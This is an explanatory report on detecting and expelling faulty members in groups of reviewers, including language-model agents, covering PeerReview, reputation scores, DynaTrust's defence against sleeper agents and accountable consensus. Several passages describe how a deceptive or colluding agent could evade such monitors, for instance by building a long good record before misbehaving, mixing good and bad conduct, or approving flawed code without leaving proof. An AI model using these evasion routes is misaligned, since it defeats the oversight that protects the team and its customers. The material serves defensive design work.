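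"Eventually" sets no deadline, and in practice the delay depends on how often the witnesses audit. In the PeerReview experiments, they audited every ten seconds. More frequent audits limit the damage but increase the traffic.

Accuracy means that no correct member ever exposes another correct member or suspects one forever. Evidence that exposes a member A must be either a log that conflicts with one of A's authenticators or a stretch of A's log that fails the replay. Both need A's signature, which no one else can forge. A correct A never signs two different entries with the same sequence number, so its log cannot conflict with its authenticators. It also records its inputs and outputs faithfully, and its software always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so its log cannot fail the replay.

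This argument holds for any number of faulty members, which is a major difference from expelling members by vote. If B, C and D collude, they can outvote A and remove it, but they can't make A sign a false log. In *Strong Accountability for Network Storage*, Yumerefendi and Chase also argue against relying on votes to establish guilt, because a majority can frame an innocent member and an attack that compromises several members at once produces what they call "groupthink". Their storage service, CATS, regularly publishes a signed digest of everything it holds, so any client can prove it if the server drops or alters a file. The server can also prove which client made a given change.

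### What PeerReview cost to run

For the 2007 paper, Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to three applications: a set of network file servers, a video stream that viewers relay to one another, and ePOST, an email service that runs on its users' own computers. They tested all three on a local cluster. By then ePOST had few users left, so for that test they replayed a day of traffic from an earlier 25-node deployment.

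One test of PeerReview closely resembled the case of S. Three faulty ePOST nodes held all the full copies of an object and denied that it existed. The client that stored the object and the client that asked for it were never online at the same time. Without PeerReview, every lookup had to fall back on a slow archive, and could have kept doing so indefinitely. With PeerReview, the other nodes exposed all three faulty nodes after their first false reply and made new copies from the archive.

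The video test bears on deterrence. One of 100 viewers tried to watch without relaying anything, and the others cut it off. When it relayed data only in response to challenges from its witnesses, it still received most of the stream but had to send more data than an honest viewer. A member that wanted to save bandwidth therefore had no reason to cheat. However, the experimenters chose the cheater's strategy in advance, so the test measured the incentive and not whether a real operator would respond to it. The test is also weak evidence about a strategic D, which might accept extra work to get one bad change merged.

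Signing was the main source of delay. The round trip for an empty request to a file server rose from 0.078 milliseconds to about 1.6 milliseconds. The added delay matters when machines in the same room exchange many small requests, but hardly matters over the internet. Yumerefendi and Chase found a similar pattern in CATS, where signatures reduced the rate of small writes (4 KB) to 42% of the unsigned rate and the rate of large writes (256 KB) to 86%.

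Auditing had a larger effect on the file servers' throughput. Each server had two witnesses and was a witness for two others, so it did its own work and repeated theirs. Throughput fell to about a third, as expected. When requests came in short bursts and the servers put off their audits until afterwards, they handled almost as many requests as servers without PeerReview. This supports the 2006 argument about average load, though only for systems with quiet periods.

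With five witnesses per node, PeerReview increased network traffic in ePOST from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second per node. The logs grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour, or about 125 gigabytes a year. Auditors can read the logs, which creates a privacy problem. Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping passwords, keys and private text out of the part of the system that PeerReview checks, but PeerReview then cannot detect faults in the parts left out.

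The number of witnesses limits how far the system can grow. If up to a tenth of the nodes may be faulty, each node needs a tenth of the group as witnesses to guarantee that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. Part of the traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ePOST could support about 130 nodes on the home broadband connections of the time.

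Each node needs far fewer witnesses if a small risk of missing a fault is acceptable. In a group of 10,000 with a tenth of its nodes faulty, the strict rule requires 1,000 witnesses per node. With ten witnesses chosen at random, the chance that all ten are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, so the chance that any of the 10,000 nodes has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. Smaller witness sets, combined with random checks for forked logs, raised the estimated limit on group size to more than 10,000 nodes. The calculation assumes that faulty nodes cannot choose whose witnesses they become, so PeerReview must not let nodes pick their own identifiers.

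A team of four reviewers would not come near any of these limits. Signatures and logs would need very little computation compared with running the models. Replay would need much more, because repeating a language model's review means running the model again.

### What the guarantees depend on

Without deterministic software, accuracy fails, because a correct member's log may not match the replay and the mismatch will look like proof of guilt. Ordinary programs often need changes to become deterministic. Haeberlen and colleagues report in the extended version of the paper that their file system sometimes used the process ID as a source of randomness when deciding where to put data. They replaced this with a function of the recorded time and made the servers handle conflicting requests one at a time. Their changes to the operating system came to 467 lines.

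In tests, PeerReview also uncovered several timing bugs in ePOST's original code, because remaining randomness made them appear in either the live run or the replay but not both. This helped with debugging, but in a live service the same mismatch would have exposed a node as faulty even though its operator had installed the official software and done nothing wrong. Language-model reviewers would have this problem far more often.

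A signature proves which key signed a message, but not who used the key. If a thief takes member A's key, the evidence will point to A. Yumerefendi and Chase note that the damage is limited because the thief cannot act for members whose keys it lacks or rewrite history that A has already committed to. But at Bashi AI, agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and those approvals would have carried a valid signature from the lead. Each agent needs its own key, which nobody else should be able to use. The identity behind the key must also last, or an exposed member can discard it and register again.

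Completeness requires at least one correct witness to audit each faulty member. Without one, the member may escape exposure, though its witnesses still cannot frame anyone. Even a brief gap in correct auditing is a risk. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that if a member's last correct witness fails before a replacement takes over, the member has a chance to fork its log without exposure.

Correct auditors may also be lazy. In CATS, clients choose how much to check, and a client that checks nothing can rely on the others, who may be thinking the same thing. Yumerefendi and Chase partly address this by making audits random, so that the server cannot know which records a client will examine. Suppose the server accepts a change to a file and later secretly reverses it. An audit finds this only if it looks at a snapshot from the period in between. If a fraction p of the snapshots would reveal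 the fault, checking d of them at random finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

When 5% of the snapshots are revealing, ten checks have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and fifty have about a 92% chance. As the server adds snapshots, the revealing ones become a smaller share, so old misconduct takes more checks to find. A hostile client could also flood the server with demands for proof. Yumerefendi and Chase suggest giving each client an audit budget and limiting how far back an audit can go.

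PeerReview has a time limit too, because members cannot store their logs forever. Proofs of guilt remain valid after a member discards old entries. A suspected member that nobody has exposed may become trusted again, but only after staying silent for as long as the others keep their logs. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping them for months.

Finally, the auditor needs a reference implementation, a copy of the software that behaves as the member should. Without one, a witness can still find forked logs, altered entries and unanswered messages, but it cannot tell whether a properly logged reply was correct. If S and the reference share a bug, the replay reproduces S's mistake and S passes the audit. Using a different implementation as the reference can reveal the bug, but a mismatch shows only that the two programs disagree, and the auditor's may be the faulty one.

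Some systems can use written rules instead of a reference copy. CATS checks its server against storage rules, such as applying writes in order and keeping each one until an authorised client replaces it. A team could similarly require D to run the permission tests before approving a change and to record the results. An approval without a recorded test would then be a provable breach. But a wrong approval would still break no rule if D had run the tests and recorded them accurately.

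## The case for reputation scores

A reviewer's track record can be evidence that it is faulty even when nothing in its log proves it. Suppose A and D have each approved 100 changes of similar difficulty, and engineers later had to revert 2 of A's and 8 of D's. No single revert proves that D is faulty, since sound reviewers miss problems too, but a reviewer with a 2% error rate would have 8 or more reverts in 100 approvals only about once in a thousand times. A reputation score lets the group act on this evidence by giving D's vote less weight.

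Reputation scores let a group act on weak evidence. The group should be nearly certain before it expels a member, but reducing a vote's weight from 1 to 0.8 does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and later good results can restore the weight. Among sound reviewers, scores can also give more weight to one that is right 95% of the time than to one that is right 70% of the time, whereas a fixed quorum gives each one vote. Nobody has to define a correct review in advance, as long as someone can tell afterwards whether the results were good.

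### The Beta rule

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn results into a score. If a member has r good results and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate of good conduct is, given the record. The added 1 and 2 represent a uniform prior, the assumption that every rate is equally likely before there is any evidence. A new member therefore starts at 0.5. Seven good results and one bad one give (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

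The counts need not be whole numbers. A partly satisfactory result can add 0.5 to each count, and important results can count for more than trivial ones, so a missed permission check could count against D more than a missed typo. Old results can also fade if the group multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless run of good results adds up to only 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so a member whose conduct changes cannot rely on its old record for long. The drawback is that bad results fade just as quickly.

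### EigenTrust and second-hand trust

Most members of a large network have never dealt with one another, so they must rely on other members' ratings, some of which may be dishonest. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) addressed this problem for file-sharing networks, where malicious members were offering fake files.

Each member i counts its satisfactory downloads from member j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones to get sᵢⱼ. It then converts these totals into shares:

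cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₘ max(sᵢₘ, 0).

The shares add up to 1, so a member cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. To judge a stranger k, member i asks the members it knows and weights their opinions by its trust in them:

tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ cⱼₖ.

Suppose A places 0.75 of its trust in B and 0.25 in C, while B places 0.2 of its trust in D and C places 0.8 in D. A's second-hand trust in D is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Repeating the calculation brings in the opinions of acquaintances' acquaintances, and eventually every member gets the same global score for D.

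A group of colluders could exploit this by rating only one another, so that trust flows in and never leaves. EigenTrust therefore gives a fixed fraction a of all trust in each round to a few members known to be reliable, such as the network's founders:

new tₖ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼₖ tⱼ + a pₖ,

where pₖ is member k's share of this guaranteed trust, and is zero for everyone else.

In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and vouched for one another, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Good members' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%. EigenTrust can spread trust through a network, but some of that trust has to come from outside the calculation, through pre-trusted members. Without them, collusion raised the malicious members' scores considerably.

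The scores also depend on masking, because several members compute each score and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues therefore expect that colluders could influence the results if they made up more than 40% of the network.

EigenTrust was less effective against members that mixed good and bad conduct. When malicious members, about a quarter of the network, supplied real files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Kamvar and colleagues also acknowledge that EigenTrust does not address a member that sends one infected file in every hundred. Under the Beta rule, such a member would score 100/102, or 0.98, after its first hundred files. That is a serious gap for code review, where one bad approval in a hundred could expose customer records.

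### How DynaTrust judges and replaces agents

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Beta rule to defend teams of language models against sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. It checks the instructions that agents send one another.

A small language model screens each instruction first. If it confidently judges the instruction benign, the instruction goes through. Otherwise a jury decides. DynaTrust picks jurors whose roles suit the task and whose trust scores are high enough, and each juror estimates the risk that the instruction is harmful and states its confidence. An estimate above a strict threshold, such as 0.85, becomes a vote of 1, and anything lower becomes 0. With vote vⱼ, trust Tⱼ and confidence qⱼ for juror j, the instruction's risk score is

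Σⱼ vⱼ Tⱼ qⱼ / Σⱼ Tⱼ qⱼ.

Suppose A votes "harmful" with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.9, while B votes "safe" with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.5, and D votes "safe" with trust 0.4 and confidence 1. Multiplying trust by confidence gives weights of 0.81, 0.45 and 0.40, so the risk score is 0.49, compared with 0.33 if all votes counted equally. D's low trust limits how much it gains by claiming certainty, whereas voting weighted by confidence alone has no such limit. However, the threshold is so strict that a juror that puts the risk at 0.8 counts as voting "safe", even though a subtle attack may arouse only moderate suspicion.

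The verdict then changes the sender's trust, which is α / (α + β). A safe instruction adds w to α, where w is larger for critical tasks. An unsafe one adds w × Ψ to β. The penalty weight Ψ is much greater than 1, so trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. Li and colleagues don't specify an exact value for Ψ.

If an agent's trust score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all its connections and starts a replica in its place. The replica has the same role and abilities but none of the old agent's memory, and it begins with a clean trust record. The team therefore doesn't lose a worker, as it usually would after an expulsion. Replacement works if the fault was in the old agent's memory, such as an instruction an attacker had planted there. If the fault is in the model itself, the replica has the same fault but still starts with a clean record.

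### How much a good record is worth

The penalty weight determines how much an agent with a good record can misbehave before it loses trust. Suppose w = 1 and the prior is uniform (DynaTrust instead starts agents at full trust). After 50 good acts, α is 51 and β is 1, so trust is 51/52, or 0.98. If good and bad acts count equally, trust after v violations is 51 / (52 + v), which falls below 0.3 after 119 violations. If each violation counts 20 times, trust falls below 0.3 after 6.

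| Good acts so far | Violations to fall below 0.3, equal weights | Violations weighted 5 times | Violations weighted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 119 | 24 | 6 |
| 500 | 1,169 | 234 | 59 |

The number of violations an agent can commit without being excluded therefore grows roughly in proportion to its good record, and a patient agent could build up a long record for that purpose. A heavier penalty lowers this number, but it still grows with the record. Even at a weight of 20, an agent with 500 good acts can commit 58 violations and stay in the team, counting only the violations that somebody detects.

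Raising the weight further would hurt sound agents that the jury wrongly flags, so the jury's accuracy limits how heavy the penalty can be. With a weight of 20, one false alarm after 50 good acts lowers trust from 0.98 to 0.71, and the agent needs 138 more good acts to get back to 0.9. If the jury wrongly flagged 10% of a sound agent's acts, the agent's trust would settle at about 0.31, just above the threshold. At 15%, it would settle at 0.22 and the agent would eventually lose its place.

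### What DynaTrust achieved

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust with four multi-agent frameworks and five language models. The agents worked on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with one attack for every five ordinary tasks. DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks, excluding those the models themselves refused. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each message without considering the sender's history, averaged 48.7%. Li and colleagues report an improvement of 41.7%, but these averages differ by 43.7 percentage points. They also report rates above 86% for every combination of framework and model, but one of the 20 rates was 85.4%.

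A comparison with a "zero-trust" version, which isolated an agent after one failed check, is better evidence for gradual scores. The zero-trust version blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust (94.8%), but the team completed only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. It also wrongly flagged 15.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 2.2% for DynaTrust. Language models make enough innocent mistakes that isolating agents after one failed check removes many useful ones.

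Li and colleagues also tested the system with parts missing. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations gives these figures:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except trust updates | 80% | 7% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2% |

Remembering past conduct added about 12 percentage points of protection and removed around two thirds of the false alarms, but the system blocked most attacks without it.

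In a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, a sleeper agent's trust score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34, partly recovered each time, and fell below 0.3 only at turn 69. Until then, the jury could still block individual instructions from the agent. But if the jury had mistaken an attack for a safe instruction, the agent's score would have risen.

The main reason to be cautious about the results is that the sleepers, once triggered, issued overtly harmful instructions, and danger is what DynaTrust checks for. Li and colleagues based the attacks on AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests. D's approval of a change with a missing permission check looks like any other approval, and the experiments provide little evidence of whether a jury would notice it. Li and colleagues acknowledge two further limits: colluding experts who dominate one field could vouch for one another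 on the jury, and the voting adds delay and computation.

### Judging messages by a model's attention

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, tried to judge messages more accurately by looking inside a language model as it processes them. They examined the model's attention heads, components that control how much each part of a text affects the processing of other parts, and found that untrustworthy messages produced distinctive patterns across the heads. They trained six simple classifiers on these patterns, one each for false facts, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression and poor language. The training data had more than 20,000 examples, and each bad example had exactly one of these faults.

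Across four attacks and three ways of connecting the agents, the method detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged about 7% to 10% of ordinary ones. A language model asked to rate the messages detected only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. The model that reads the messages can differ from the one that runs the agents. Llama 3.1 8B judged messages from the stronger GPT-4o almost as well as its own.

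The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over its latest 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker, and it removed no sound agents when there was no attack. Because the record covers only 20 queries, an agent with 500 earlier good acts gets no more leeway than one with 50. But the threshold is very lenient. If an agent sent bad messages half the time and the classifiers caught 85% of them, it would collect nine or ten flags in 20 queries, well short of the 17 needed for removal. The rule worked in the tests because the attackers were persistent. He and colleagues discuss attackers that build up trust before striking, but did not test any.

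Removing agents did not always add much to filtering their messages. When fully connected agents answered physics questions and an attacker injected errors into one agent's outputs, the group answered wrongly 74.5% of the time with no defence, 49.1% with filtering, and 48.8% with removal as well. (The rate with the defence on and no attack was 42.6%.) Removal helped much more against an attack that rewrites messages in transit so that the group refuses its task. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 23.5% with filtering, and to 1.4% with removal. But the agent whose messages are rewritten may be working correctly. A low score can show that bad messages appear to come from an agent without showing that the agent is at fault. Checking a signature on each message would at least show whether someone had altered it in transit.

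### Where the verdicts come from

Every reputation score summarises earlier verdicts on an agent's conduct, so it can be no better than those verdicts. In the Beta system and EigenTrust, the other party to a transaction gives the verdict. This works reasonably well for file sharing, because someone who downloads a song can usually tell whether it plays, but the user of a code review often can't tell whether the review was sound.

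Individual agents are also hard to score when several of them debate a question and give one answer, because feedback on that answer does not show how much each agent contributed. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and estimates the quality of each agent's proposal, partly from its agreement with the other proposals and partly from a small language model's assessment. Agreement can be misleading when most agents make the same mistake, so the method avoids counting copies of one model as independent support.

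They also tested the older rules on groups of ten agents, giving each rule estimated quality scores as feedback. On competition mathematics problems with no attackers, a plain majority vote got 59.25% right, and neither the Beta rule nor EigenTrust did better. With three malicious agents, the Beta rule was the best of the existing methods, at 54.4%. MiniRep, which also examines each current answer before weighting it, reached 66.75% without attackers and 62% with them. Using past conduct therefore helped somewhat under attack, but checking the current answer as well helped more.

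In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. It rated each group answer and estimated each agent's contribution, and the system adjusted the agents' scores accordingly. In teams where three of five agents deliberately introduced subtle errors, giving these scores to the model that wrote the final answer raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. This is encouraging, since the adversarial agents were in the majority and their errors were less obvious than DynaTrust's attacks. However, plain majority voting was even more accurate on these problems, partly because the adversarial agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion.

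When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell by 54%. On a coding benchmark, even the original judge was too unreliable for the scores to help. They concede that a judge good enough to fix this might do better answering the questions itself. A defender of reputation scores can reply that an expensive model or a human expert could check only a sample of each agent's work, and the resulting score would indicate how far to trust the rest. But this assumes that an agent behaves the same way on unchecked work.

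In code review, the best verdicts come from what happens after the merge, such as failed tests, reverted changes and security incidents. This evidence doesn't depend on another model's opinion, but it can arrive late. A missing permission check may go unnoticed for months, and until someone finds it, D's approval counts as a good act and raises D's score.

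## The case for masking first and expelling afterwards

A group can use both masking and detection. If a quorum stops D's bad approvals from taking effect, the others can take their time examining the evidence before they replace D.

Researchers in distributed computing have developed a stricter version of this idea called accountable consensus. While deviants are few, the quorum masks them. If there are enough of them to break the agreement, the signed votes they used to break it prove who they are, and the others can expel them and restart. *Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) presented the first algorithm of this kind. It guarantees ordinary consensus when fewer than n/3 of the n members are malicious. With n/3 or more, sound members may reach conflicting decisions, but they can then identify at least n/3 of the members responsible.

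### How conflicting decisions expose their authors

The proof comes from quorum intersection, the same property that keeps a masking group safe. Suppose C and D collude against A and B, and the quorum is three. C and D sign "merge" with A and "reject" with B, while message delays keep A and B from seeing each other's votes. A then holds a certificate (a quorum of matching signed votes) from A, C and D, and B holds one from B, C and D. A sound reviewer votes only once in a round, so C's and D's signatures on both certificates prove them guilty.

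In general, two quorums of 2f + 1 members in a group of 3f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, so f deviants cannot cause such a conflict. If one does arise, every member in the overlap broke the rules. Deviants therefore cannot break the agreement this way without exposing more than a third of the group.

This is less simple when a decision takes several rounds, because a sound member may change its vote from one round to the next. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, a member that casts a final vote for a value "locks" on that value. If the round fails, members send signed reports of their locks to the next leader, who must attach 2f + 1 of these reports to any new proposal. Suppose A, C and D cast final votes for "merge" in round 1, and A receives the certificate but B hears nothing. B leads round 2, but C and D sign reports that leave out their locks, and A's report arrives late. B sees no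 lock on "merge" and proposes "reject", which B, C and D approve.

C and D each voted only once per round, so a search for double votes would not catch them. But their final votes in round 1 contradict their reports in round 2, and they signed both. Comparing A's certificate with the reports attached to B's proposal reveals the contradiction.

### Design details that decide who can be blamed

In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked out how many culprits an investigator could prove guilty after a disagreement in several protocols. These included versions of Castro and Liskov's protocol, of HotStuff (a later protocol that sends fewer messages) and of Algorand (a blockchain protocol). All are safe with up to f deviants, but they differ greatly in the evidence they leave when there are more than f.

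| Protocol | Relevant detail | Culprits an investigator can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and Liskov, with signatures | Members sign every vote | f + 1 |
| Castro and Liskov, with shared-key tags | Votes carry no signatures | 0 |
| HotStuff, first version | Votes state the round of the certificate behind the proposal | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, second version | Votes contain a hash of that certificate | f + 1, using records from f + 1 sound members |
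| HotStuff, third version | Votes contain neither | At most 1 |
| Algorand | Members may act on the absence of messages | 0 |

The shared-key tags fail because the sender and recipient hold the same key. A can be sure that a vote came from C but cannot prove it to B, since A could have made the tag itself.

The HotStuff versions differ by a single field in each vote. A locked member may switch to another value if the leader shows it a certificate from a later round. When the vote records that certificate's round, an investigator can tell whether the switch was legitimate. Without the record, a member that broke the rule can claim to have seen a later certificate, and nobody can disprove it.

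The same details can put sound members at risk of being wrongly blamed. HotStuff's original voting rule sometimes allowed a sound member to vote for a proposal that cited an outdated certificate. Sheng and colleagues found that their algorithm would have identified such a member as faulty, so they tightened the rule. The change does not affect HotStuff's safety or liveness, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the need for it.

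Researchers disagree about how much overhead accountability adds. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2020), in *Brief Announcement*, argue that protocols like Castro and Liskov's need extra logs, and that the number of rounds these logs must cover grows with the size of the group. Sheng and colleagues reply that this follows from a narrow definition of accountability, in which the two members who disagree must find the culprits by themselves. If an investigator can also ask other members for their records, the signed version of the protocol needs almost no extra communication. This broader definition seems more useful for a team of reviewers whose operator can read every log.

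Designers may not have to settle these details separately for each protocol. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes ABC++, a general method for adding accountability to existing protocols.

A smaller group, however, gives up most of its accountability. When members know the longest time a message can take, 2f + 1 of them can be enough to mask f faults. Sheng and colleagues prove that in any protocol of this size, deviants can cause a disagreement that leaves proof against at most one of them, even if the investigator sees every member's records. Suppose that in a group of 101 members that masks 50 faults, 50 members decide one way and 50 the other, each half reports hearing nothing from the other half, and the remaining member took part in both decisions. The records prove that member guilty, but they would look the same whichever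 half had deliberately stayed silent, so 50 of the 51 deviants escape.

In the signed version of Castro and Liskov's protocol, an investigator is guaranteed to identify f + 1 culprits only if there are at most 2f deviants. With more than 2f, the investigator may be unable to prove that anyone deviated.

### Expelling the culprits and restarting

Proof of guilt does not by itself repair the group. After C and D's attack, A has merged the change and B has rejected it. A and B must now agree on whom to expel and which decisions still stand, but their method for reaching agreement has just failed.

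Basilic, a family of protocols described in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, expels members while a decision is still in progress. Members compare the signed messages they have received, and if two messages from one sender conflict, they exclude the sender and carry on. Basilic can reach consensus whenever

n > 3t + d + 2q,

where t is the number of fully Byzantine members, d the number of deceitful ones (which send conflicting messages) and q the number of benign ones (which may crash or stall but do not cause disagreement). A group of ten can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members, or three deceitful and three benign ones together. A deceitful member uses up the least tolerance because its own messages give the others grounds to expel it. A silent member leaves no such proof, and a Byzantine member can do either kind of harm.

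The quorum h must satisfy h > (n + d + t)/2 to ensure agreement and h ≤ n − q − t to guarantee a decision. For either mix of faults in the group of ten, seven is the only quorum that meets both conditions. A group can set a higher quorum if conflicting votes are the main concern, or a lower one if crashes are.

The ZLB blockchain uses Basilic to recover from larger attacks. If Byzantine and deceitful members make up between one third and two thirds of the group, with the Byzantine ones below one third, sound members may disagree for a limited time before they expel enough culprits to restore consensus. A payment system built on ZLB covers losses from this disagreement with deposits that the attackers forfeit. Deposits can replace stolen money, but they can't undo a leak of customer records.

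Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, put ZLB's limit lower, at five ninths of the group, and point out that ZLB sets no limit on the age of the decisions that recovery can undo. Their own procedure does set one, and it works with any accountable protocol. It assumes a known upper bound, Δ*, on message delays around the time of an attack, which can be generous, such as an hour on a network that normally delivers in under a second.

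Each member treats a decision as provisional until 2Δ* has passed without a conflict. Member A's certificate reaches every sound member within Δ*. If one of them already holds a conflicting certificate, A hears about it within another Δ*. If A hears nothing, every sound member has accepted the same decision.

When a conflict appears, members stop work and send one another signed copies of their decision logs. A leader proposes a list of members to expel, with proof against each, and a log from which to restart. The restart log is the longest sequence of decisions that more than half of the remaining members' logs share, so it keeps every decision that has passed the 2Δ* wait. Only members not on the list vote on the proposal, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. Each attempt lasts 8Δ*, and if a deviant leader wastes one, another member leads the next.

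A simple majority is safe at this stage because the expulsions have left honest members in the majority. Suppose fewer than two thirds of the original members are deviant. The proofs remove at least one third of the original group, all of them guilty, so the deviants who remain make up less than one third of the original group. The honest members make up more than one third, so they outnumber the remaining deviants.

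In a group of nine with a quorum of six, for example, any two quorums share at least three members, so one or two deviants cannot cause a disagreement. Three or four can cause one, but this exposes at least three of them, who are then expelled. The new group has six members and at most one deviant, which is too few to cause another disagreement. Five deviants can cause two disagreements. The first leaves two deviants among six members, and the second exposes both.

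Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that these limits are the best possible for protocols that keep the usual one-third guarantee. If more than two thirds of the members may be deviant, no protocol can limit both the number of disagreements and how far back recovery has to go. They also prove that the second limit is impossible without some bound on message delays.

A software team could apply the result by deploying each merged change only after the 2Δ* wait. As long as the assumptions hold, recovery would never withdraw a change that was already handling customer records. The team may not need the automated vote, though. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed it for ledgers with no administrator whose authority everyone accepts, whereas a company that runs its own reviewers can have an engineer check the proofs and restart the group. The engineer would also have to add members, because removing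 C and D leaves only A and B, which are sound but too few to mask any faults.

### When members come and go

All of this depends on a fixed membership list. Many groups of software agents start and stop members according to demand, and their operators may want decisions to continue with whichever members are running. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) proves that no protocol can guarantee both progress while members come and go and proof of which members were at fault after a disagreement.

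The argument compares four situations. In this example, agents A, B, C and D must decide which of two incompatible changes to merge first.

1. A and B are online and receive the first change. C and D are offline. The group must keep working, so A and B merge the first change.
2. C and D are online and receive the second change. A and B are offline. C and D merge the second change.
3. All four are online, and C and D are deviant. They ignore A and B and behave exactly as they did in situation 2. To A and B this looks like situation 1, so they merge the first change.
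4. All four are online, and A and B are the deviants. They ignore C and D and behave as in situation 1. C and D merge the second change.

Situations 3 and 4 leave the same two sets of records, so an investigator cannot tell which one occurred. The investigator would have to blame C or D in situation 3, and A or B in situation 4. An investigator who must never convict a sound member therefore cannot convict anyone. With a fixed quorum of three, neither pair could have merged anything. The quorum makes accountability possible, but it also halts the group when two members are offline.

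Neu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping two records. The first grows continuously and is safe while fewer than half of the online members are adversarial and messages arrive on time. The second is a checkpointed copy of the first that may fall behind, but any conflict in it exposes at least a third of the full membership as faulty. In a test with 4,100 nodes around the world, a quarter of them adversarial, the first record kept growing and the second periodically caught up. Each user can choose which record to rely on. They suggest that a coffee shop might accept a payment on the first record, even though it could later be reversed, while a car dealer would rather wait for the second. Similarly, a software team could deploy changes to a test server once they appear in the first record, and to production only once they appear in the second.

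### Using suspicion to strengthen masking

Detection can also help a group before its agreement fails. In *ByzID*, Duan, Levitt and colleagues (2014) placed a small trusted monitor beside each server in a group. The monitor checks that the leading server gives all the others the same instructions, skips no requests, handles them in order of arrival and does not stall. If the leading server breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the offending messages and the group replaces that server. Because the leading server can no longer send conflicting instructions, 2f + 1 servers are enough to mask f faults, so masking one fault takes three servers instead of four.

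The saving holds only if attackers cannot take over the monitors, although the monitors may crash. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that ByzID stops only the attacks its monitors can recognise. A similar monitor beside D could ensure that D sent everyone the same vote, but it could not check whether the vote was right.

Less reliable evidence can help too if there is enough of it. Suppose A receives a hint about D's trustworthiness with each message, and each hint is independently right 70% of the time. One hint is nearly useless. But if A goes by the majority, it will misjudge D less than 2% of the time after 25 hints, and less than once in 10,000 times after 101. In general, if each hint is right with probability ½ + ε, the chance of error after m hints is at most

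exp(−2mε²).

Agents averaging numbers could use such hints to decide which neighbours to listen to. A trimming rule works only while there are at most f deviants, because it selects which reports to discard from the numbers alone. Trust hints are independent of those numbers, so in principle sound agents could ignore even a deviant majority once they had identified it. Deviants could still influence the early averages, but the agents could limit this by collecting hints for a while before they start averaging.

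The weak point of this method is its reliance on independent hints. If every hint about D comes from a model with the same blind spot, 101 hints are little better than one. A deviant that can influence the hints could also turn the group against a sound member. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2026) addresses this problem by assuming nothing about the quality of the predictions its protocols receive, which may even be adversarial. It notes that an earlier design by Ben-David and colleagues used predictions about members to reach agreement more efficiently, but did not guarantee comparable resilience.

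### Bad approvals without conflicting votes

Accountable consensus produces proof when sound members reach different decisions. In code review, the greater danger is that they all reach the same wrong decision. If A overlooks the missing permission check, and C and D deliberately approve the change, it has its three votes. The records are then identical to those of a good merge, with one certificate, only valid signatures, and no member contradicting itself.

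Colluding reviewers would have good reason to prefer this method, because C and D expose themselves if they sign conflicting votes and someone compares the certificates. Approving bad changes creates no proof of guilt, and it succeeds whenever A or B misses the flaw. If A and B each independently miss a given flaw 10% of the time, at least one of them will miss it 19% of the time, so C and D can get about one bad change in five merged.

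Conflicting certificates would be rare on most software teams because a code-hosting service such as GitHub collects the votes and performs the merge, so all reviewers see the same result. Accountable consensus is most useful where no such trusted server exists, for example when several companies run reviewers jointly and none wants another to keep the official record. Even there, Sheng and colleagues' methods apply only after a disagreement, and members that stall the group by withholding messages leave no comparable proof.

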